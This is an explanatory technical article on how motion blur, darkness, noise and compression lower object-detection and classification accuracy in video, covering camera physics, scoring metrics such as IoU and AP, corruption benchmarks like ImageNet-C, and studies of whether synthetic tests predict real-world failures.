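# How motion blur, poor light and compression reduce computer-vision accuracy in video, and how to test for it before deployment

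## How video loses detail, and how a vision system's accuracy is scored

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects a picture contains, where they are, and what the people in it are doing. Most current systems are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. Most of those pictures are clear, but the video these systems process in use is often much worse. A police officer's body camera swings when the officer runs, a car's camera films unlit roads, and a drone's radio link carries only a small part of what the sensor recorded. Motion blur (smearing caused by the camera or an object moving while the shutter is open), darkness, noise and compression tend to occur together in such footage, and a model that scores well on clear photographs can do far worse on it. How much worse depends partly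 on quantities like speed and light, which an engineer can estimate before installation, and partly on the method used to count errors.

### How a camera makes a frame

A digital sensor is a grid of pixels that convert incoming light into electrons and store them. According to *Pixels and sensors* (2025), a chapter of an unfinished imaging textbook, the circuitry starts each frame by clearing every pixel of leftover charge. Each pixel then collects electrons for a period called the exposure time, and the readout electronics amplify the resulting voltage and convert it to a number. Video at 30 frames per second limits the exposure time to about 33 milliseconds, and in sunshine a camera may need less than one millisecond.

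The exposure time t and the aperture, or lens opening, determine how much light the sensor gets. Photographers give the aperture as an f-number N, which is the focal length divided by the diameter of the opening. The light collected is proportional to t/N², so halving the exposure time darkens the image as much as multiplying the f-number by about 1.4. *Control systems* (2025), from the same textbook, combines the two settings in a single exposure value, log₂(N²/t), where each increase of 1 halves the light.

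Gain, the third setting, amplifies the sensor signal without collecting more light, so it brightens a dark frame and its noise alike. In *JOCA*, a study of cameras designed together with the software that processes their images, Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025) write a pixel's brightness as exposure time × gain × the light arriving at the pixel. Many machine-vision cameras have a fixed aperture, so an automatic controller can adjust only exposure time and gain. If the pixels collect too few electrons, a dark coat disappears into the noise; if they collect too many, they fill up, and everything in a bright sky or a headlamp comes out at the same maximum value.

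Most consumer sensors also read their rows one after another, a design called rolling shutter. *Rolling vs Global Shutter*, by Teledyne Vision Solutions, gives example values of 10 microseconds per row and 2,048 rows, which put the bottom of the picture about 20 milliseconds behind the top. A vertical pole crossing the view at 1,000 pixels per second moves 20 pixels in that time, so it appears to lean by that much. Shortening the exposure doesn't reduce the lean, which comes from the delay between rows. A global shutter removes the lean by exposing every pixel at once, though Teledyne Vision Solutions warns that it adds readout noise and limits frame rates.

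### What motion blur removes

A frame is never quite an instant. *Dual-Exposure Imaging with Events* (2026) models a long-exposure picture as the average of all the instantaneous images that fell on the sensor while it was collecting light. A point that moved during that time spreads its light along its path, and the length of the streak follows from similar triangles. For motion across the view at a steady speed, as derived in Opticks' *Dynamic Contributors to the MTF*, a reference page on sharpness in moving cameras, it is

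L = f · v · t / Z

where f is the focal length, v the speed, t the exposure time and Z the distance. If f is in pixels (the focal length divided by the width of one pixel, so that a 4 mm lens over 4-micrometre pixels gives 1,000), then L is in pixels too.

If a camera has a focal length (f) of 1,000 pixels and a cyclist 10 metres away crosses its view at 10 metres per second, the cyclist's image moves at 1,000 pixels per second. An exposure of 1/1000 s leaves a streak of 1 pixel, which hardly matters, but an exposure of 1/60 s leaves a streak of about 17 pixels.

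Doubling the distance halves the streak, but it also halves the cyclist's size in the picture, so distance helps less than the formula suggests. Recognition depends on the streak's length relative to the object, and this ratio is v · t divided by the object's real width, regardless of the distance Z. At 10 metres per second and 1/60 s, the cyclist travels 17 centimetres during the exposure. Features of about that size along the direction of travel, such as a face, smear into their surroundings at any distance, while a ten-metre lorry remains clearly recognisable.

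When the camera rotates, the streak is roughly f · ω · t, where ω is the turning rate in radians per second, whatever the distance to the subject. A camera that pans at 90 degrees per second with the same lens moves the whole picture at about 1,570 pixels per second, or 26 pixels in 1/60 s. Someone walking past at 1.5 metres per second, again 10 metres away, would smear by only 2.5 pixels. Turning is therefore likely to be the bigger problem for a body-worn camera.

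The effect of vibration on video depends on how its period compares with the exposure time. Opticks gives the example of a 10-millisecond exposure. A vibration at 1,000 cycles per second completes ten swings in that time and softens the picture in every direction, whereas one at 50 cycles per second completes half a swing and leaves a directional smear. At one cycle per second, the movement is too slow to blur a single frame, but the video visibly sways. If the exposure is lengthened to 100 milliseconds, the 50-cycle vibration also softens the picture in every direction, and the slow sway begins to smear it.

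The damage from a streak depends on the fineness of the detail. Picture a pattern of light and dark stripes lying across the direction of motion, with u cycles per pixel (u is the spatial frequency; stripes that repeat every 10 pixels have u = 0.1). Blur replaces each point with the average over L pixels of the pattern, and averaging a sine wave over a length L multiplies its contrast by

|sin(πLu) / (πLu)|

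For very coarse stripes this is close to 1. It first reaches zero at u = 1/L, where the streak covers exactly one light and one dark stripe, which average to flat grey. The table applies the formula to the two exposures of the cyclist.

| Stripes repeat every | Contrast left at 1/1000 s (1-pixel streak) | Contrast left at 1/60 s (16.7-pixel streak) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 64% | 3% |
| 10 pixels | 98% | 17% |
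| 16.7 pixels | 99% | 0% |
| 40 pixels | nearly 100% | 74% |
| 100 pixels | nearly 100% | 95% |

The 17% in the second row is slightly misleading because the stripes are faintly visible but in the wrong positions. Between the first and second zeros, the expression inside the absolute-value bars is negative, which means light and dark have swapped places. At a zero, no contrast remains for sharpening software to amplify. Stripes that run along the direction of motion keep their full contrast, so a frame blurred by horizontal motion can have crisp horizontal edges and no vertical ones.

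### Why darkness and blur come together

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so even a steady lamp gives a slightly different count in each exposure, a variation called shot noise. When a pixel collects n electrons on average, the count has a standard deviation of √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is n/√n, or √n. *Control systems* gives the example of a very dark pixel that collects 4 electrons on average, where the standard deviation and the signal-to-noise ratio are both 2.

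Suppose a pixel collects 1,600 electrons in 1/1000 s by day, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 40. At dusk, with a sixteenth of the light, the same exposure collects 100 electrons and the ratio falls to 10. The camera can lengthen the exposure sixteenfold, to just under 1/60 s, which restores the 1,600 electrons and the ratio of 40 but stretches the cyclist's streak from 1 pixel to 16. Or it can keep the short exposure and apply a gain of 16, which restores the brightness but leaves the ratio at 10. OpenMV's *Exposure and gain*, documentation from a maker of small machine-vision cameras, explains that the amplifier multiplies noise along with signal, so more gain does not improve the ratio. As a compromise, the camera can lengthen the exposure fourfold, which gives a ratio of 20 and a streak of 4 pixels.

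The noise model that Yan and colleagues use in their simulations leads to the same place. For a pixel of final brightness I, the variance of the noise is

σ² = g · σp² · I + g² · σr²

where g is the gain relative to a calibrated setting, σp the strength of the photon noise and σr that of thermal noise in the sensor. Hold the final brightness constant and raise g to 16, and the first term grows sixteenfold, its standard deviation fourfold. The second term grows with the square of the gain, which is bad news for shadows. Shot noise at least shrinks as the signal does, but read noise, the contribution of the electronics, does not depend on signal strength, as *Photon Transfer Noise Sources* sets out. With 5 electrons of read noise, a shadow that yields 160 electrons by day has a ratio of about 12. Cut the light to a sixteenth and it has 10 electrons and a ratio of 1.7. That is a loss by a factor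 of seven, where shot noise alone would have cost a factor of four.

A drop to a sixteenth of the light is a mild case. An overcast day gives about 10,000 lux and a lit street about 10, a thousandfold difference. No video camera can lengthen its exposure that much between one frame and the next, so cameras lengthen exposure and raise gain together. Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, report that on construction sites at night this makes the picture noisy and smears moving workers and machines.

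Some consumer cameras lengthen their exposure in dim light enough to blur moving edges severely. Imatest, a company that sells camera test equipment, slid a chart sideways in front of three cameras at 1,000 lux and at 100 lux, and measured how many pixels an edge took to climb from 10% to 90% of its brightness. The GoPro Hero 9 exposed for 5 milliseconds in the brighter light and 17 (about 1/60 s) in the dimmer, and the moving edge widened from 1.98 pixels to 9.11. In the dim light, the edge was only 1.02 pixels wide when the chart was at rest, and edges parallel to the motion stayed at 1.12, as the averaging model predicts. The LabPano Pilot Era lengthened its exposure from 12 to 45 milliseconds, and its edge widened from 0.88 to 6.34 pixels. The GoPro Max 360 lengthened its exposure only from 5 to 9 milliseconds, and its edge widened from 1.26 to 1.90 pixels.

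None of the three cameras lengthened its exposure tenfold to match the tenfold loss of light, so each must have raised its gain or recorded a darker picture. These are example figures from three products, and they can't be used to check the blur formula because the chart's speed isn't given. But they show that two cameras can produce quite different kinds of bad video in the same dim room.

One way to ease the trade-off between motion blur and noise is to take several short exposures, align them and add them up. Adding k frames gives k times the electrons and, where shot noise dominates, √k times the signal-to-noise ratio. *Control systems* explains that alignment may fail when objects pass in front of one another, which limits the method in the moving scenes where it would be most useful. Another way is to take a single short, dark exposure and repair it afterwards. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging*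 (2026), a review of methods for combining exposures, treats this as an open problem in which motion sharpness, noise, shadow detail and highlights must be traded off against each other. It recommends working on the raw sensor data instead of simply brightening the finished picture.

### What compression removes

Lossy video coding discards part of what the sensor recorded. An encoder for a format such as H.264 divides each frame into blocks and predicts most of them from similar patches in frames it has already coded. For each predicted block, it stores only a displacement and the residual, which is the difference between the prediction and the real block. A transform then rewrites the residual as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a coefficient for its strength. Almost all the loss comes from the next step, quantisation, which divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds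 the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, coefficients of 83, 7 and −3 are decoded as 80, 10 and 0. With a step of 40, they are decoded as 80, 0 and 0. Fine patterns usually have small coefficients, so they vanish first. A larger step lowers the bitrate, the number of bits used for each second of video. If an operator fixes the bitrate, the encoder increases the step size whenever the scene becomes hard to predict. The operator can instead fix the constant rate factor (CRF), which keeps quality roughly steady while the bitrate varies. A higher CRF means stronger compression. In the common encoder x264, the scale runs from 0 to 51 with a default of 23, and adding 6 roughly halves the bitrate. Noise changes from frame to frame and cannot be predicted, so grainy night footage uses up bits that could otherwise store real detail.

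### How to score a model

The simplest task is classification, where the model gives one label to a whole image. The model's accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly, so a model that labels 800 out of 1,000 images correctly has an accuracy of 80%.

An object detection model has to find the objects in a frame and give each one a box, a class label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The usual measure of how well a box is placed is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 17 pixels too far to the right, the length of the cyclist's streak, the overlap is 83 × 100 = 8,300 square pixels. The total area is 20,000 − 8,300 = 11,700, and the IoU is 0.71. A common rule accepts a box at 0.5 or above, so this one passes. For a distant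 object 40 pixels square, the same 17-pixel error gives an IoU of 920 / 2,280, or 0.40, and the detection counts as both a false alarm and a missed object.

Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that it found. A model can buy one with the other, since reporting only its most confident detections raises precision and lowers recall, and average precision (AP) exists to score the whole range of that bargain in one number. Here is a test with four real cars and five detections, in order of confidence:

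| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each car is worth a quarter of the recall. The first two came at a precision of 1.00, the third at 0.75, and the fourth never came, so AP = 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.69. (Where precision rises again further down the list, benchmarks credit the higher value.)

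If blur lowers the model's confidence in the first car from 0.95 to 0.50 and nothing else changes, the model still finds the same three cars, with the same two false alarms. But a false alarm now ranks above two of the cars, so AP falls to 0.63. The change is much bigger for somebody who runs the system with an alarm threshold of 0.8, because it now reports one car instead of two. AP gives little information about how a system behaves at the one threshold its owner has chosen.

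Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. Many papers follow the convention of COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs, and also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which rewards tightly placed boxes. AP₅₀ uses only the 0.50 threshold, so it is more lenient. Papers that follow COCO often write plain "AP" for the mean over classes, and scores may appear as percentages or fractions, so 31.8 and 0.318 are the same. The confidence cutoff also affects the score. Feng and Zhou report 27.1 AP for an ordinary camera's detector when they drop detections with a confidence below 0.1, and 31.3 on the same frames when they keep every detection. Scores from studies with different rules are therefore a poor guide to which conditions are harder.

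A loss of accuracy can be stated in percentage points or as a percentage of the original score, and the two can give very different impressions. In a driving simulator, Yan and colleagues mounted models of two commercial cameras, one from FLIR and one from Basler, in the same place on a car, and trained an object detector together with the automatic exposure control. At the noise level they had measured on a real camera, the FLIR setup scored 0.318 mAP and the Basler 0.289. With the noise multiplied by 20, the FLIR scored 0.234 and the Basler 0.276. The FLIR's loss could correctly be reported as 8.4 percentage points or as 26% of its original score, and the Basler's as 1.3 points or 4%.

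Noise also reversed the order of the two cameras, which matters more in practice than either percentage, because a buyer who relied on the clean result would have chosen the worse camera for noisy conditions. The Basler probably did better in noise because its pixels have nearly six times the area and so catch more light, although the sensors also differ in size. Stronger motion blur did not reverse the order, and the FLIR still led by 0.271 to 0.255 at four times the normal blur. These results come from simulation, with a detector trained under these conditions. A detector trained only on clean images would presumably lose more accuracy.

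Blur, darkness and compression degrade video by accident, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for the change to an image that does the most harm to a particular model's answer. Attackers often use the model's own internal calculations to find this change, which can be too slight for a person to notice. A test for accidental damage measures the typical loss of accuracy over the conditions a camera will meet, while a test for attacks measures the worst loss that an opponent with given means can cause, so neither result can replace the other. Standard sets of artificially degraded images test for accidental damage. Their makers apply blur, noise and darkening by fixed recipes, regardless of which model is being tested.

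## Standard sets of artificially degraded images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for later tests of this kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich degraded each validation photograph in ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes, in 75 ways, using 15 corruptions at five severities each. The resulting set, ImageNet-C, has three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four changes labelled as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four labelled as digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). They discourage training on these corruptions because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions, including Gaussian blur, for use during development.

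### What the recipes do to a picture

The motion-blur recipe replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a short line. In yamle, a software library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, the weights follow a bell curve, so the middle of the line counts most, whereas a real exposure at steady speed gives every point of the path equal weight. The strength of the blur depends on how far the line reaches on either side of its centre and on σ, the width of the bell curve. The fourth column below converts each setting into the evenly weighted streak that would spread the light equally widely, as measured by standard deviation.

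| Severity | Reach each side (pixels) | σ (pixels) | Equivalent even streak (pixels) | Share of a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 17 | 8% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 24 | 11% |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 28 | 12% |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 36 | 16% |

The filter smears the whole picture in one direction, as a turning camera does, so it can't produce a sharp street with one blurred cyclist. The direction varies at random from image to image, by up to 45 degrees either side of a starting line. Yamle's copy replaces the original blur function to avoid depending on an outside library. Its code calls the starting line horizontal but fills in a vertical one, so the streaks always lie within 45 degrees of vertical and never match the sideways smear of a panning camera. "Motion blur, severity 3" can therefore mean somewhat different filters in different studies.

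The simulation of shot noise follows the physics more closely. The code treats a white pixel as if it had collected an average of 60 photons at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5, which gives signal-to-noise ratios of 7.7 and 1.7. Even severity 1 is noisier than the pixel that collected 100 electrons at dusk, which had a ratio of 10.

The brightness corruption in ImageNet-C only makes pictures brighter, by adding between 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the 15 corruptions simulates a darker scene, although the set does include the noise found in night footage.

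### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the share of images that a model mislabels under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A second measure subtracts the errors that each model already makes on clean images:

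Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Corruption error and relative corruption error can disagree. AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of clean images, and ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015, mislabels 23.9%. If motion blur, averaged over severities, raised those figures to 80% and 60%, ResNet-50's corruption error would be 60/80, or 75%, which looks like a solid improvement. But blur would have added 36.5 points to AlexNet's error rate and 36.1 to ResNet-50's, so the relative corruption error would be 36.1/36.5, or 99%. ResNet-50 would make fewer mistakes on blurred images because it makes fewer on clean ones.

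The real results were similar. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, with 78 for motion blur, but its relative mCE was 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Larger networks did better on both measures, and ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. These networks are old now, but the scoring method is still used. Anyone planning a deployment needs AlexNet's own error rates to convert an mCE back into an accuracy.

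### From labels to boxes

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three sets of images with labelled boxes. COCO-C uses the everyday photographs of COCO, Cityscapes-C uses street scenes filmed from a car, and PASCAL-C uses an older and easier photo collection. They dropped AlexNet from the scoring. With P(c, s) as the detection score under corruption c at severity s, mean performance under corruption is

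mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σₛ P(c, s)

and relative performance under corruption is rPC = mPC / P(clean), the share of its clean score that a detector keeps.

Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, fell from 36.3 AP to 18.2 on COCO-C (keeping 50% of its score) and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes-C (keeping 33%). Michaelis and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger on Cityscapes-C because Cityscapes has many small objects. This is consistent with how IoU is calculated, since a fixed error in pixels lowers IoU more for a small box. Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector they tried, kept 65% of its score on COCO-C, falling from 50.6 to 32.7.

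Replacing Faster R-CNN's backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, with a stronger one raised the corrupted score by about as many points as the clean score, except on the blurs. More elaborate methods for placing the boxes left rPC at about 50%, presumably because they can't recover detail that the backbone has already lost.

Relying on rPC alone is risky because it can rise even when a model gets worse. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO images repainted in the textures of random artworks, to make it rely less on fine texture. Its rPC rose from 50% to 66%, but only because its clean score fell from 36.3 to 21.5. Its score under corruption also fell, from 18.2 to 14.1. Training on ordinary and repainted images together raised the score under corruption from 18.2 to 20.4, while the clean score fell only from 36.3 to 34.6.

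The amount a corruption changed the pixels was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the detector lost. Fog and brightness changes altered every pixel but reduced the detector's accuracy only slightly, because they left local structure intact. Impulse noise greatly reduced accuracy even though it changed few pixels. A small pixel difference from a reference picture may therefore be the wrong test for accepting a camera.

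### Newer detectors on surveillance footage

Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2025) report scores in *OD-VIRAT* for somewhat newer detectors, the latest from 2022. Their images come from fixed cameras, mostly on rooftops, that filmed car parks, streets and construction sites by day. They trained five families of detector on 12,501 frames and tested them on 2,786, first clean and then with Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and elastic distortion at all five severities. The table shows one large variant from each family, and its last column is the second score divided by the first.

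| Detector | Clean mAP | Mean mAP under corruption | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 75.0 | 49.0 | 65% |
| RetinaNet | 70.8 | 44.8 | 63% |
| RTMDet | 59.2 | 47.0 | 79% |
| DETR | 53.3 | 34.3 | 64% |
| YOLOX | 52.9 | 41.1 | 78% |

These detectors kept more of their accuracy than Faster R-CNN did in 2019, but the comparison is loose. Ullah and colleagues used four corruptions instead of fifteen, and their training and test frames share camera positions, so the test backgrounds also appeared in training. The ranking within the table is more informative. RetinaNet led RTMDet by more than 11 points on clean frames but trailed it by 2 on corrupted ones. Accuracy again fell most for small objects, with Deformable DETR's score dropping from 64.9 to 30.7 for small objects and from 97.5 to 87.0 for large ones.

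Ullah and colleagues report the losses from motion blur at severity 5 as rough ratios. RetinaNet and Deformable DETR each fell to about a third of their clean scores, which would leave RetinaNet at about 24, down from 70.8. RTMDet lost about two-thirds of its severity 1 score, and DETR dropped below 10 on every version of the mAP. Yet RetinaNet and YOLOX still did comparatively well in a sample frame at severity 3. A detector that looks sound at severity 3 can be close to useless at severity 5, which is a reason to test the whole scale.

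The recipe blurs the whole image, but a camera bolted to a roof rarely turns, so its footage would rarely look like that. A running person would blur while the car park behind stayed sharp. The motion-blur results are therefore best read as a stress test of the detectors, not as a forecast of how the cameras would perform.

### Do artificial corruptions predict real failures?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argued that they mostly don't. They ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, some with artificially altered images and some with unaltered images from new sources. Their main methodological point concerns a confounder. A model that is better on clean images tends to be better on everything, so a high score on a second test set shows little about robustness as such. They therefore fitted a trend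 line β through the standard models, which predicts accuracy on the second set from accuracy on the first, and measured how far each model lies above it:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

If the trend predicts 70% for a model and it scores 72%, its effective robustness ρ is 2 points.

Taori and colleagues then tested whether models with high effective robustness on artificial corruptions also had it on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation was very weak (0.24). Most techniques for making models robust helped little or not at all on these unaltered photographs. Training on much larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it helped only slightly.

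This evidence is a weaker objection for blurred and dark video. ImageNetV2 measures a model's accuracy on a new sample of photographs that were not selected for poor quality, so a model could handle blur very well and still score no higher on it.

Two of the other test sets are more relevant to video because they consist of real video frames. For each labelled frame, Taori and colleagues took the 20 nearest frames, which look nearly the same to a person, and scored the model on the one it handled worst. Most robustness techniques failed on these sets too. Models trained against deliberate attacks beat the trend line by an average of 6.7 points on one of the sets, but this training lost so much accuracy that ResNet-50 models trained this way still scored 8.5 points lower on those worst frames than the standard ResNet-50.

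Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, responded by testing models on real blur. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 pictures from 100 classes. Results on these pictures correlated with results on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs, and training on artificially distorted images improved both. The same kind of training barely helped with shop fronts photographed in a different country, where error rates roughly doubled whatever the method. Their explanation is that artificial distortion prepares a model for changes in texture and local image statistics, which include blur, but not for a change of country. The results therefore support testing with artificial blur. However, the pictures are stills that people chose to upload, and some are presumably out of focus rather than blurred by motion.

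Light is a harder case for the artificial tests. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a dark room with a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on the screen and photographed each one repeatedly with the lamps on and off, while varying exposure time, aperture and ISO (the camera's gain setting). This produced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 real photographs. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and measured its accuracy:

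| Fine-tuning of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, resizing and flips only | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With basic and advanced artificial distortions | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| With real photographs from the dark room | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| With artificial distortions and real photographs | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The artificial distortions raised the ImageNet-C score by 6.4 points but did not improve performance under real changes in light and camera settings. A buyer who compared the first two models only on ImageNet-C would expect an improvement that does not occur under those real conditions. The added distortions are probably more like those in ImageNet-C than like a badly exposed photograph.

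Camera settings mattered more than any of this training. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 32.2% of images correctly with automatic exposure, 80.1% at the best manual setting and about 5% at the worst settings. Automatic exposure may have scored low because a bright screen in a dark room causes light meter errors, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a street. ImageNet-ES also has no motion blur, because the pictures on the screen stand still and a quarter-second exposure only makes them brighter. Baek and colleagues note that a glowing screen doesn't reflect light as real objects do.

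*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to artificial tests. It scored models for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, on Cityscapes images with the 15 artificial corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Across models, the average artificial score and the real score had a correlation of 0.759, and the paper concludes that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) goes further, concluding from the same kind of comparison that researchers do not need to photograph bad conditions at all.

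The results for single conditions don't support that advice. Performance on artificial snow correlated strongly with performance on real snow (0.867), but the correlation for fog was weak (0.349). The brightness corruption correlated weakly with real night (0.270), as expected, because it makes pictures brighter. Artificial frost, which overlays a photograph of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did. ACDC has no category for motion blur, so the study adds nothing to the evidence from the Flickr photographs on that condition.

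The correlations of 0.759 and 0.24 also measure different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, and a generally better model will score higher on both sets. Taori and colleagues remove that shared component first and find little correlation left. The first approach is enough for choosing between two models, because it doesn't matter why one is better. Someone who wants to know whether a particular training technique will help at night needs the second.

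Neither kind of correlation shows how large a loss will be. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on daytime driving footage, and it scored 30.0 AP by day and 21.5 at night. Adding repainted images to its training raised the night score by 1 point, whereas the same change had raised the Cityscapes-C score by 5 points. Anyone relying on the artificial test would have correctly expected an improvement at night but overestimated its size.

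### Three problems with using them for video

These sets degrade each image independently. Applied frame by frame to a video, the motion-blur recipe would draw a new direction each time, so the smear could turn by up to 90 degrees between frames. Real blur lasts as long as the movement that causes it. Many video systems combine several frames so that a good frame can make up for a bad one. If a detector misses a person in 30% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten frames in a row is about six in a million. But an officer who turns quickly for a third of a second can blur all ten. A test that degrades each frame independently would therefore make such a system look much safer than it is.

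Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a companion set that is closer to video, ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly changing frames. They counted how often a model's answer changes from one frame to the next. When the picture slowly changed in scale, ResNet-18's answer changed at 15.6% of the steps. This measures stability rather than accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score.

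The severity numbers also have no physical unit. Severity 2 of motion blur corresponds to a streak of about 17 pixels. With the 1,000-pixel lens used earlier, that streak could come from the cyclist at 1/60 s or from a camera panning at 90 degrees per second with an exposure of about 1/90 s, and the severity number doesn't distinguish between them. Its meaning also changes with resolution. Yamle's copy uses one list of settings for all images larger than 64 pixels, so the streak at severity 5 covers 16% of a 224-pixel image but less than 2% of a 1,920-pixel video frame. Severities aren't equivalent across corruptions either, so a model that copes with fog at severity 4 but fails with blur at severity 3 doesn't necessarily handle fog better than blur on the road. A perturbation sweep that uses speed and exposure time as its settings avoids the problem.

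An average can hide a model's weakness in the condition that matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world, but mCE and mPC weight all 15 equally, so frost counts as much as motion blur. The owner of a body camera could reweight the published scores by how often each corruption occurs, if the study reports them separately. Agnihotri and colleagues instead take a model's lowest score over all the corruptions at one severity. Across their models, this minimum tracked performance in real bad weather slightly better than the mean did, and the two were so closely related that either would do for ranking. But they can give very different forecasts of a model's accuracy. On the surveillance frames, RetinaNet lost about a third of its score on average, falling to 44.8, but about two-thirds under the strongest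 motion blur.

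## Object detection from a moving camera

A handheld or vehicle-mounted camera shakes, jerks and doubles back, so it rarely moves in the straight line that standard blur simulations use. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, simulated this kind of movement, measured how much accuracy a detector lost, and tested five possible explanations for the loss, each with its own remedy. They used Faster R-CNN and a deblurring network from 2017, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it puts very different remedies through the same test.

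### A simulated shake

Their virtual camera wanders about a small grid. At each step its velocity changes by

Δv = P · (r − I · x)

where r is a random push, x the camera's displacement from its starting point, I the strength of a pull back towards that point, and P the amount of shake. Now and then the camera also jerks in a random direction. The largest of three values of P gives a nervous tangle, the middle one a back-and-forth movement and the smallest a nearly straight line. The path then serves as a blur kernel, a grid of weights that spreads each pixel's light as the moving camera would have.

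A full path is 96 pixels long. Shortening it simulates a shorter exposure, and the four shortened paths are about 4, 10, 19 and 48 pixels long. The same kernel blurs the whole picture, which suits a turning camera better than a car driving forwards, where near objects smear more than distant ones.

On sharp COCO photographs the detector scored 58.5 AP₅₀. As the path grew from 4 to 96 pixels, the score fell to 51.0, 32.6, 15.8, 8.8 and finally 4.6. (The published tables print identical figures for all three kinds of shake. They probably belong to the back-and-forth kind, because at the two longest exposures the system of specialist networks described below scores almost exactly what its back-and-forth specialist scores alone.)

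Sayed and Brostow also tested on three collections of more realistic blur. GoPro and REDS make each blurred picture by merging successive video frames, while RealBlur uses paired cameras with linked shutters, one taking a long exposure and the other a short one. None of the three has labelled boxes, so Sayed and Brostow ran a stronger detector, DetectoRS, on the sharp pictures and treated its output as the truth. The scores therefore measure agreement with DetectoRS, and its mistakes count as correct answers. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 35.9 on sharp pictures to 19.6 on blurred ones for GoPro, from 42.0 to 24.4 for REDS and from 42.4 to 29.0 for RealBlur.

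### Five remedies

The table gives AP₅₀ on the COCO photographs. "Trained on blur" means trained on a mix of 10% sharp and 90% blurred images. This training alone raised the score under the longest blur from 4.6 to 31.4 and lowered the score on sharp images by 2 points. Several of the remedies build on this training, so it is the fairer baseline for them.

| Method | Sharp | 10-pixel path | 19-pixel path | 96-pixel path |
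|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 58.5 | 32.6 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| Deblur, then original detector | 55.5 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 6.3 |
| AugMix | 59.3 | 38.1 | 20.7 | 8.2 |
| Original detector with adjusted statistics | 52.1 | 31.3 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Trained on blur | 56.5 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 31.4 |
| Deblur, then detector trained on blur | 53.9 | 48.4 | 40.4 | 15.9 |
| Squint | 55.7 | 51.8 | 46.2 | 31.4 |
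| Trained on blur with off-centre boxes | 55.9 | 49.2 | 40.8 | 25.7 |
| Specialist networks | 58.6 | 53.8 | 47.7 | 35.9 |
| Trained on blur, expanded boxes* | 56.7 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 38.4 |
| Specialist networks, expanded boxes* | 58.6 | 56.4 | 51.0 | 43.8 |

*Scored against expanded boxes; the other rows use the original ones.

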